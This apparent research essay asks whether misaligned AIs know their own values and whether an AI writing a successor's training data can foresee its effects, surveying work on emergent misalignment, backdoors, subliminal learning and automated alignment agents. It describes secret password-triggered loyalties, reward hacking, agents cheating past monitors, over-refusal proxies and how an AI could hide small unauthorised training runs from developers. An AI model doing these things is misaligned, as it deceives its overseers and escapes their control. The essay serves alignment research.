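The exploratory post *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers AIs that humans understand better than the AIs understand themselves. It calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. Such an AI is unknowingly misaligned if its human overseers are more confident than the AI itself that it will behave this way, and more confident about which goals are behind the behaviour.

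An AI might act well for years because taking over has never occurred to it, perhaps because developers removed such stories from its training data. When an obvious opportunity arises, it might think it over and decide to try. Another AI might have a secret loyalty that only a password activates. If someone had asked either AI about its intentions beforehand, it could have given a sincere and reassuring answer, and a lie detector would have found nothing. Goal misgeneralization fits this pattern well, since a model that has learned the wrong goal could also be unaware of it.

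An AI may not realise the truth about its values even after it first misbehaves, because copies of a model don't necessarily share memories, and cheating on a coding task is weak evidence that a model will later try to take over. Inoculation prompting can weaken that evidence further. Developers tell a model in training that a particular bad behaviour is allowed and, in the version the post describes, that it doesn't mean the model is misaligned, so the model has less reason to draw conclusions about itself from its own conduct.

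The post estimates how common this would be among misaligned AIs in the near future by multiplying three guesses:

- 25% that the AI can't learn its values through introspection
- 30% that it can't learn them by reflecting on its past behaviour or on what it would do in imagined situations
- 60% that it can't learn them by running experiments on itself, while humans can learn them by experiment

The product is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

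Multiplying the three guesses works only if the conditions are independent, or if each guess assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The post doesn't specify which applies, and independence seems unlikely, because an AI that is bad at introspection is probably bad at reflection too. If the second and third figures rose to 60% and 80% for such an AI, the result would be 12%. With other figures, it could be anything up to 25%.

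The 25% is a guess about future AIs, which developers may have trained to introspect. It looks far too low for the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested in the summer of 2026, at least for dispositions that span many situations.

The estimate also leaves out the case where neither the AI nor its overseers know that the AI is misaligned, which matters a great deal for training successors. On the post's figures, 7.5% of misaligned AIs would fail at both introspection and reflection. The estimate's 4.5% covers those whose overseers find out when the AI doesn't. In the other 3%, either the AI finds out by experiment or nobody does.

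A reader commenting on the post questions whether a misaligned AI must be coherent across contexts. The argument is easier to believe if misalignment appears only in some long interactions. A model might know its current character quite well but know very little about the others it could drift into.

### An author that is wrong about itself

Suppose an AI author has learned to hire the cheapest crew but describes itself as following the charter. If it writes its successor's training data from that description, it will train the successor to follow the charter, a goal it doesn't have itself. The successor might end up with better values than its author, because the description is close to what the developers wanted. If the author had been hoping to preserve its own values, it would have failed without noticing.

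The danger is in training material that isn't based on the description. When the author labels cases one at a time, its labels may follow its real dispositions, and it will sometimes approve a cheap crew that the charter rules out. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a small share of such examples undid most of the charter training, and Askin and colleagues' teachers passed on their faults even through answers that looked harmless. The successor would then learn one goal from the documents and another from the examples and scores.

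The author would also have no particular reason to suspect that it favoured cheap crews. If its developers asked whether it did, it would say no, and they might take that as a sign that the data was safe. Either the author or its developers could check by running a copy of the author on voyages where the cheapest crew breaks the charter.

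## Can a model predict what training will do?

An author can check its own habits by running a copy of itself, but it can't run a successor that nobody has trained yet. Before training, it has only the planned data, the model that training will start from, and its own judgement about how the data will change that model. That judgement has to cover subjects that aren't in the data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

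In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they used two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and 6,000 examples, which contained only code. On other subjects, the models began to give dangerous advice, behave deceptively and write that AI should enslave humans, an effect called emergent misalignment.

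How often fine-tuning on a narrow subject leads to misaligned answers on other subjects depends on the data, the model and the test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave such answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment even after training on two sets of harmless preferences, at rates of 5.9% and 4.5%, compared with 4.0% in another team's experiment with insecure code.

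Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, described a likely cause in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A model will have read about few characters who are malicious about Python and decent about everything else. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar and explains the bad code equally well, so inductive bias favours it. Evans added that his team doesn't have a full explanation.

The group's later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), describes an experiment with no bad examples in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer and a favourite soup, that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler. Afterwards the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. This is closer to goal misgeneralization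 than the insecure code experiment is, because a reviewer could have objected to the code but would have found nothing wrong with any single fact.

A human reader might still guess Hitler from the list. Evans pointed out that a model could know enough to recognise a much more obscure person, and his team got a similar effect with early US presidents. An AI author might well spot such a pattern before a human did, but only because it had read more history, and it wouldn't need to know anything about itself to do so.

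Ordinary tests can also miss the effect. In another experiment, the group trained a model on recipes, and only those with fish or seafood contained a harmful ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An author would have had to predict both that the model would become misaligned and that maritime topics would trigger the misalignment.

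### How well people predict side effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that Betley's team, at least, had not expected it, though results like these are easy to call predictable afterwards.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured what experts can foresee. They first needed many more datasets that looked ordinary but changed an unrelated behaviour without giving a reader any hint of the change, so they automated the search. In one of their four methods, an AI writes a short description of a dataset, and an AI then produces about 150 examples from it. The researchers fine-tune a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on the examples, test it for the unrelated behaviour, and let the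 AI revise the most promising descriptions.

The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending driving after drinking and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

Machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several of them, so a random guess was right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

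That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. When the model missed the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also caused. Giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. But the model also does much better than the researchers under a stricter rule that accepts only the intended behaviour, scoring 57% against their 21%, while random guessing would score 12.5%.

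This is the most direct evidence that an AI author could foresee the effects of training better than a human author. It doesn't involve self-knowledge, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol made predictions about a small model from another company. A human author could ask GPT-5.6 Sol the same question.

Such predictions could help developers catch problems with training data before releasing a model. Ye and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which was found after release to have become more dishonest because of business-skills data used in its training. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

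### Why reading the examples is not enough

An AI that is writing training examples can try to predict their effect by putting them in its own prompt and seeing how it answers a question. In-context learning often gives much the same result as fine-tuning when the question resembles the examples, but it is a poor guide to how fine-tuning will change answers on other subjects.

Suppose the examples give slightly harmful career advice, and a user then asks how much to invest. A model that has only read the examples in its prompt may refuse to give unethical advice, while a copy fine-tuned on them may recommend putting everything into the stock market. The answers can differ because fine-tuning changes the model, whereas a model that reads the examples is unchanged and interprets them with its safety training still in effect.

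Either in-context learning or fine-tuning can generalize better. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested both on specially built datasets and found different inductive biases, with in-context learning sometimes generalizing better. A model that used in-context learning to predict the result of training could therefore expect its successor to draw a conclusion that training never teaches it.

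Prompting can sometimes have a similar effect to training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which harmful examples in the prompt produced emergent misalignment, and more of it when instructions told the model to prioritize the context. But if the result depends on such instructions, the author has to know which ones make a prompt's effects match those of training, and it can learn that only by comparing the two.

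### Training a model to predict its own training

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to close the gap by training. They wanted a model that could read a sample of data in its prompt and answer as it would if it had been fine-tuned on that data. One training step works like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one domain, such as slightly harmful career advice.
2. Ask the copy questions from another domain, such as finance, and record its answers.
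3. Give the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, followed by one of the finance questions.
4. Adjust the original model so that its answer becomes more like the fine-tuned copy's.

The researchers split 100 domains of advice in half, using one half for training. Each pair had one domain as the source of examples and one, possibly the same one, as the source of questions, so the 50 training domains gave 2,500 pairs. The remaining 7,500 pairs included at least one domain not used in this training. For each of those 7,500 pairs, an AI judge scored the predicted answers and the fine-tuned copy's real answers for evil from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far apart the scores were.

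They compared the trained predictor with three simpler ones. One was the original model with the examples in its prompt and no special training. The other two used shuffled real results. In one, the shuffled results still showed how badly models tend to answer in a given question domain, whatever they were trained on, and in the other, they still showed how bad the effects of a given training domain tend to be, whatever the question.

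The method failed with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, where both mixed-up baselines beat it. Its scores were badly calibrated, but the deeper problem was that there was little to predict. The choice of training data made almost no difference, because the question domain alone was enough for a nearly perfect forecast. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the method beat every baseline on all three groups of unfamiliar pairs.

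The researchers stress that this proves little about foresight. A person who has seen a few cases of bad advice in one domain leading to bad advice in another can easily guess the rest. The researchers then tested the method on trivial preferences and habits. It also did well there on a 14-billion-parameter model, but a human could have guessed many of those links too. For instance, a model trained to say that it dreams of being an artist also tends to say that it handles stress through creative activities.

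The predictions were wrong in one harder case. The researchers fine-tuned a model to answer questions about places by giving the old German names of cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. When they asked it for a country that suffers from aggression and one that is aggressive, it named Poland and Germany. The model before fine-tuning, with the examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia. The trained predictor named Belgium and Montenegro.

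The researchers looked for cases that would surprise a human, including nine from the weird generalization work, but couldn't reproduce any on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they had nothing to test the method on. Ye and colleagues' datasets now provide such cases. Their effects appear in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and experts can barely predict them.

Even success on those datasets would not by itself show self-knowledge, because the predictor learned from records of what fine-tuned copies did, and another model could learn from the same records. Binder and colleagues' comparison with a second model would settle whether the predictor was using self-knowledge if it were applied to the effects of training instead of present behaviour, but the project's baselines did not include it. Blandfort and Pawar met another difficulty, which is that training a model to predict itself changes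 the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

### Adding a dataset to an untrained model

Another approach doesn't ask the model for a prediction at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run every training example through the untrained model and record its internal activity at the last word or word fragment. Then they average:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here hᵢ is the activity that example i produces in a given layer, and n is the number of examples. The average h is a kind of signature of the dataset. Next they give the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the signature to its activity in every layer as it works out the answer:

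ã = a + α × h

The model's normal activity is a, the altered activity is ã, and α sets how strongly the dataset affects ã. If the altered model outputs "panda" more often than the original, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect.

The researchers tested this on subliminal learning, using data that human and AI reviewers had filtered to remove every example that seemed related to the target. The table gives the share of answers naming the target for Qwen3-14B.

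| Target of the hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions were good. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction, but not that the preference would take over the model almost completely. For New York, it predicted a small rise instead of a collapse. Still, a keyword search and GPT-4o, which read the data for meaning, found nothing in any of the four datasets.

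The figures also depend on the choice of α. The researchers tried values between 0 and 8 and took the best result as the prediction, but an author that doesn't yet know the outcome has no obvious way to tell which value is best. In the Reagan test, raising α to 3 mostly lowered the predicted preference again, because large values make the model produce repetitive nonsense.

The method was less precise on safety. Training on ordinary instructions with no safety content raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%, but the method predicted 52.10%. Training on secure code unexpectedly raised the rate slightly more than training on insecure code (to 47.85% versus 45.40%), while the method predicted about 45% for both.

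However, the panda prediction took only about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with about 2,500 seconds for the actual fine-tuning. In the Reagan case, four examples were enough to show the direction of the change.

None of this uses self-knowledge, because the information comes from the model's activity as it processes the data, not from its descriptions of itself. A human or an AI author with access to the weights could run the calculation, but no amount of self-knowledge would let a model run it without that access.

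### Persona vectors and distance from the data

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, also use averages of a model's internal activity. Researchers average the activity when the model is instructed to be evil and again when it is instructed to be kind, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the trait. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans's work on these vectors is compared to a dial that can turn the trait up or down but doesn't explain everything the model understands by "evil".

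Such a vector can be built only for a trait someone has already named. An author could therefore use it to check whether a dataset pushes a model towards malice or flattery, but not to discover an unexpected trait. Wang and colleagues' signature comes from the data alone, but the author still has to choose the test questions, and questions only about animals would not have revealed the preference for Reagan.

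Li, Dai and colleagues doubt that a single direction for misalignment exists. They extracted such directions from models trained on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A direction found with one dataset may therefore be useless or harmful when applied to a model trained on another.

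They propose a simpler measure, the distance between a question and the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They compared this distance with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were on 822 real user prompts. The correlation averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

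That is a strong relationship, though it partly reflects how they measured it. They averaged the prompts in batches of up to 20, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the correlation for the model layer where it was highest. The measure also predicts only where misalignment will show, on the assumption that the data will cause it. An author worried about a dataset could use it to decide which questions to test, much as someone who knew about the fish recipes might have started with questions about harbours.

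The format of the training data mattered as well as its meaning. When the researchers changed the format of datasets but kept the content the same, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. An author that judged its examples only by their meaning would miss this effect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' results on values support the same conclusion.

### Asking the model about its own training

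Only one of these studies, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), directly asked models to forecast the effects of training on themselves. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and checked for 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and resistance to oversight. Each forecasting question names a model, a dataset and a behaviour, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning will increase the behaviour. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change caused by fine-tuning that model on harmless data.

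The researchers scored forecasters by how well they ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of the forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| How often the model already showed the behaviour before training | 0.410 |
| The model's own forecast about itself | 0.448 |
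| Forecasts by 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four prepared measurements | 0.785 |
| The same four measurements, combined by a fitted formula | 0.801 |

Models did slightly worse than chance at predicting how training would change them. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a failure of introspection, because these models were weaker than the frontier models that made predictions about them, and may just be bad at forecasting. A fairer test would have had each model also predict how training would change the others.

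The top row of the table uses the model's measured behaviour before training, which is what a model with perfect self-knowledge would report. That measurement alone did not help predict which behaviours training would increase.

The fitted formula's predictions depend mostly on an analysis of the training data. An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a short report on anything that might corrupt a model. Another step scores how coherently the data encourage each kind of bad behaviour. Of these scores, the formula relies almost entirely on the highest, even when predicting a different behaviour, because data that strongly encourage one bad behaviour tend to affect others too. The formula also uses how often each behaviour increased in earlier runs and how often the model already showed it. In the researchers' analysis, the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of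 model did, so a model's knowledge of itself can add little to the prediction, at least among models as similar as these.

Frontier models did badly in Chen and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in Ye and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ in an important way. Ye and colleagues' readers knew that every dataset had a side effect and picked it from a list of eight. In Chen and colleagues' test, the behaviour increased in only about 22% of cases, and the forecaster had to say which. An author choosing data is in a position like the forecaster's, because it doesn't know whether anything will go wrong.

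It is unclear how useful even the best forecasts are in practice. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples misbehaved less on multiple-choice questions, but in long simulated conversations the benefit was too small to be sure of.

### Does it help to remember one's training?

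Knowing its training history might help an AI author predict what further training will do, because nobody can read everything that matters from billions of weights. In principle, the history should add nothing to a complete knowledge of the current weights and the training algorithm's stored values, because the past affects further training only through them.

*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) tested this on very small networks with about 21,000 weights each, roughly 80,000 times fewer than the small Qwen model in Ye and colleagues' search. The researchers trained some networks on the same few tasks over and over, some on a new task each time, and some on tasks that conflicted. Then they trained all of them on one common task. At several points during this last stage, they copied each network, trained the copy for 100 steps on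 something new, and measured how quickly it learned.

They tried to predict this speed from 748 measurements of the network's current state, first alone and then with a summary of the network's history. Adding the history made the predictions 21% worse on average. They had decided beforehand to count the history as useful only if it made the predictions at least 10% better.

The result is weak evidence, because the final test used only 6 of the 42 histories. The plausible range ran from 92% worse to 8% better. The researchers calculate that they needed about 200 test histories or more to detect a 10% gain reliably. Their larger history model also seems to have overfitted, doing well on the histories it learned from and badly on new ones.

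A companion experiment on 1,560 small training runs found that a run's history can help predict its outcome. After 12 rounds of training out of as many as 240, a forecast based on the run so far predicted the final error 30% better than the current error did. After 48 rounds, there was no clear difference. After seeing the results, Hofmann and Mäder proposed that history helps only while the current state doesn't yet predict the outcome well.

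These findings are about how fast networks learn and how accurate they become, not directly about their goals. If they hold for large models, a model's own training history would be most useful for predicting the early part of its successor's training. But that history comes from a different network, so it could serve only as one example of how such training tends to go, and developers have records of many such runs.

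### From one model to a larger successor

A forecast may be right for the model that was tested and wrong for a successor ten or a hundred times its size. Still, side effects seem to carry over between models more often than might be expected. Ye and colleagues trained five other models from two families on the datasets they had found with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. About 72% of the datasets produced the same side effect in all five, and 82% produced it in a model eight times larger.

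But surprising effects carried over between models less often. A dataset's effect appeared in all five models 84% of the time when all the AI auditors had correctly predicted it, but only 53% of the time when none had. So results from a small model are least reliable for the effects that an author is least likely to foresee by reading the data. Some effects did not reappear when the researchers retrained the same model on the same data.

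To test whether their formula carries over from weaker to stronger models, Chen and colleagues fitted it on the 12 weakest models and scored it on the 5 strongest, with datasets left out of the fitting. The score of 0.801 comes from this test, and splitting the models at random gave a similar result. They also had frontier models make forecasts after seeing how weaker models had turned out when trained on the same data. These forecasts were less accurate than the formula's, even though the formula used no such results.

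Being larger doesn't seem to make a model safer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relation between size and susceptibility to emergent misalignment, although it had only one training run for each combination. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways, so a correct forecast of the rate could still miss the kind of misbehaviour. Evans thinks the relation to size is poorly understood, but says that larger models are clearly not immune and can do more harm when misaligned. He described an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage real safety research.

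These studies cover fine-tuning on small datasets, mostly 150 to a few thousand examples. A successor trained from scratch, or with a lot of reinforcement learning, could turn out differently.

Simpler quantities have been forecast across a much larger gap. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) gave a general-purpose prediction model the records of earlier training runs. From the results of smaller language models, it predicted the average benchmark score of models with up to a billion parameters to within 1.6 percentage points, though it underestimated the best ones. The smaller runs had already used every recipe for the training data, so the test covered a change in model size but not in data.

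In August 2026, Li and Liu also publicly predicted how the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would fall during the training of a model with 535 billion parameters. They used records of four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large run. A month later, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the forecast that the project's own team had made from the smaller runs. Without the data from the large run, Li and Liu's method would have had an error of 0.079, worse than the team's.

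Loss is easy to follow because developers record it throughout training. To correct its forecast of a successor's values in the same way, a model would have to choose situations in which to test those values, then run the tests early in training.

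## What cheap experiments on successor candidates can show

An author that can't predict what a dataset will do can find out by training a small model on it. It writes several versions of the data, trains a successor candidate on each, runs the same tests on every candidate and discards those that misbehave. Then it varies the best version of the data and repeats the process. Langosco and colleagues could have caught the CoinRun agent's proxy this way without suspecting it beforehand, as long as a few of their test levels had the coin in an unusual place.

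Such a search doesn't need a theory of inductive bias, because the training run shows which solution the bias favours. But its tests must include cases where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. Otherwise, the author may keep the candidate that best pursues the proxy.

### Who gets to run the experiments

An AI author seems well placed for this work because it is fast and cheap to run, and it can use many copies of itself, some to train candidates and others to judge them. It can also use its own values to judge candid
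behavior that the written rules don't cover.

Developers can get nearly all of this by asking for it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with very little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic introduced agents that tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. In both projects people chose the problem and provided the computers, so the people who commissioned the work benefited from its low cost and high speed.

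Developers can also use a panel of judges made up of as many copies of the model as their budget allows, plus other companies' models, which may not share its faults.

They can also ask for the author's verdict on odd cases and compare it with the other judges' verdicts. But if the author has learned a proxy goal, its experiments may select for that goal. For example, an author that preferred the cheapest crew might pass candidates that share this preference and fail those that follow the charter.

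Developers also control the processors, so an AI that experimented without permission would have to keep its training runs small and hidden, and it would get much less feedback on them. A half-hour run on one processor might escape notice, but a week on 96, the scale of some recent searches, probably wouldn't.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The most thorough test so far came out in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, one kind at a time. Each search worked like this:

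1. Four agents survey the published research. Five others then each propose a training method and write a short paper on it before they see any result.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or that copy answers from the agent or any stronger model.
3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five public tests of the bad behaviour. It disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
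5. The score goes on a shared leaderboard and the agent tries again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero.

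| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Said things it knew to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in material it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's group shape what it wrote about them | 60% |
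| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. For almost every failure, they also held in audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

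Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research to propose methods under the same rules. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favors the agents. They kept the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure, while the researchers never saw a result and couldn't try again. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's general abilities, and a second attempt often fixes such faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat it as a direct contest either. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

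The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

Once people had chosen what to measure, their ideas about how to improve it made no detectable difference. Thirty searches that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, though the agents in both groups had read the same published research.

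Another monitoring model checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. None of the 39 became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

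In most of the study, a strong model trained much weaker ones, but in one experiment a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had been through some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. This is a small step up in capability, consistent with the argument for small steps.

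Sonnet 5 could create data but couldn't change the training method. A Petri audit scored each candidate on ten failures. The researchers rejected any candidate that got significantly worse on one of the ten, refused more harmless requests, or showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

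This published experiment comes closest to the case of an AI author with a more capable successor, and its result is impressive. The claim that Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's own alignment training is less certain, because Anthropic presumably trained the released model for many things this audit doesn't measure, while Sonnet 5 worked on the audit score directly. Nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real successor would probably undergo. Effects from small datasets can be fragile. In the trading-voyage experiment, 164 contrary examples undid most of the charter training.

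The experiment also provides little evidence about foresight. People had picked the ten failures and the audit, so Sonnet 5 never had to imagine a goal that nobody was looking for. It found good data by trying things and keeping what scored well. The researchers included no comparison that could show whether self-knowledge helped. An equally capable model from another company, given the same tools and the same 60 hours, might have done as well. In the main experiments, the researchers banned copying the agent's answers so that the agent couldn't pass its own good behaviour on to the target.

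### Choosing which experiment to run next

Even experiments that need little computing compete for processors, so choosing them well yields more information from the same amount of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research problems, such as choosing pre-training data or defending a model against adversarial prompts. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of processor time.

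Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems with the same agent writing their code, and models are scored against the best human attempt on each problem. A model scores 2 if it reaches the expert's result with half the processor time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, mostly because of the experts' time.

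This is a fairer contest than the one with the 28 researchers, because the experts could learn from their results and had an AI to do the work. The AI still chose experiments more efficiently. But the experts weren't allowed to ask an AI which experiment to run, as a developer or human authors with access to Opus 5.5 could.

Every problem came with a reliable score, which an author worried about proxy goals doesn't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the result for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts it was compared with could still see their scores, and with only four problems the drop isn't statistically significant, but a drop is unsurprising. Without the scoring method, Opus 5.0 built its own tests, often from public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden one was.

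Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the best attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping such repeats would be a mistake in a search for proxy goals, because some of Wang and Murfet's models learned to count parentheses while others, trained on identical data, learned to check nesting.

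*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found less evidence of good judgement when the models had to come up with the question themselves. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed follow-up experiments, forecast the results and ranked the proposals. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments. A model's top-ranked proposal was more likely than a random pick to be the one AI auditors valued most, but there was no evidence that it was better than the one the model wrote down first.

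Kanke also asked fresh copies of each model to forecast the results from the paper and the proposals alone. The model that had designed the experiments was not measurably more accurate than its fresh copy, even though it had searched the literature and could read the code. On one paper, the four larger models made eight attempts in total, and all eight began with the same check. If copies of an AI author think this much alike, running more of them will not find many more distinguishing cases.

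### When the search finds a loophole

A search for good candidates rewards anything that raises the score, including proxy goals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed this by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection test instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests that the team hadn't used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. On another unused test, it closed 69.4%. The model had learned something that worked in some unfamiliar settings but not others, and the score it was trained for didn't show which.

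The researchers repeated the jailbreak experiment with three teams of agents, each working on a different test. Every team improved on its own test, but the winning fixes' average change on tests the teams hadn't seen was close to zero. How well a fix generalizes depends on which test the agents used, and the researchers say this is hard to predict without running the experiment. They recommend using as many tests as possible.

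The jailbreak teams also encountered a familiar proxy. On a test that contains only harmful requests, refusing every request earns the same score as refusing only harmful ones. On one of the tests, the methods that the researchers rejected because they made models refuse too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. On another, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

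Larger searches had the same problem. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters against a Petri audit of ten failures. The highest-scoring candidate got 48.0 on a combined scale that runs up to 100, but the best acceptable one got 21.6. Of the 73 rejected candidates, 69 had failed the check for refusing harmless requests. The check worked because the researchers had expected this proxy and had already written cases that distinguish it from the intended goal. A candidate that had learned a proxy they didn't expect would have ranked first.

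Searching harder may not help much either. On a ten-point audit scale for deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. The pattern was similar for prompt injection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited only four methods for each failure and don't claim to know why this happened, but one possibility is that methods in the top half of the leaderboard were overfitting to the tests.

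### What a clean record proves

Suppose a candidate passes every trial. If it misbehaves with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, an author can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Each audit in the week-long searches had 548 conversations. A model that behaved perfectly in all of them could still misbehave as often as once in 183 conversations, or about 5,500 times in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

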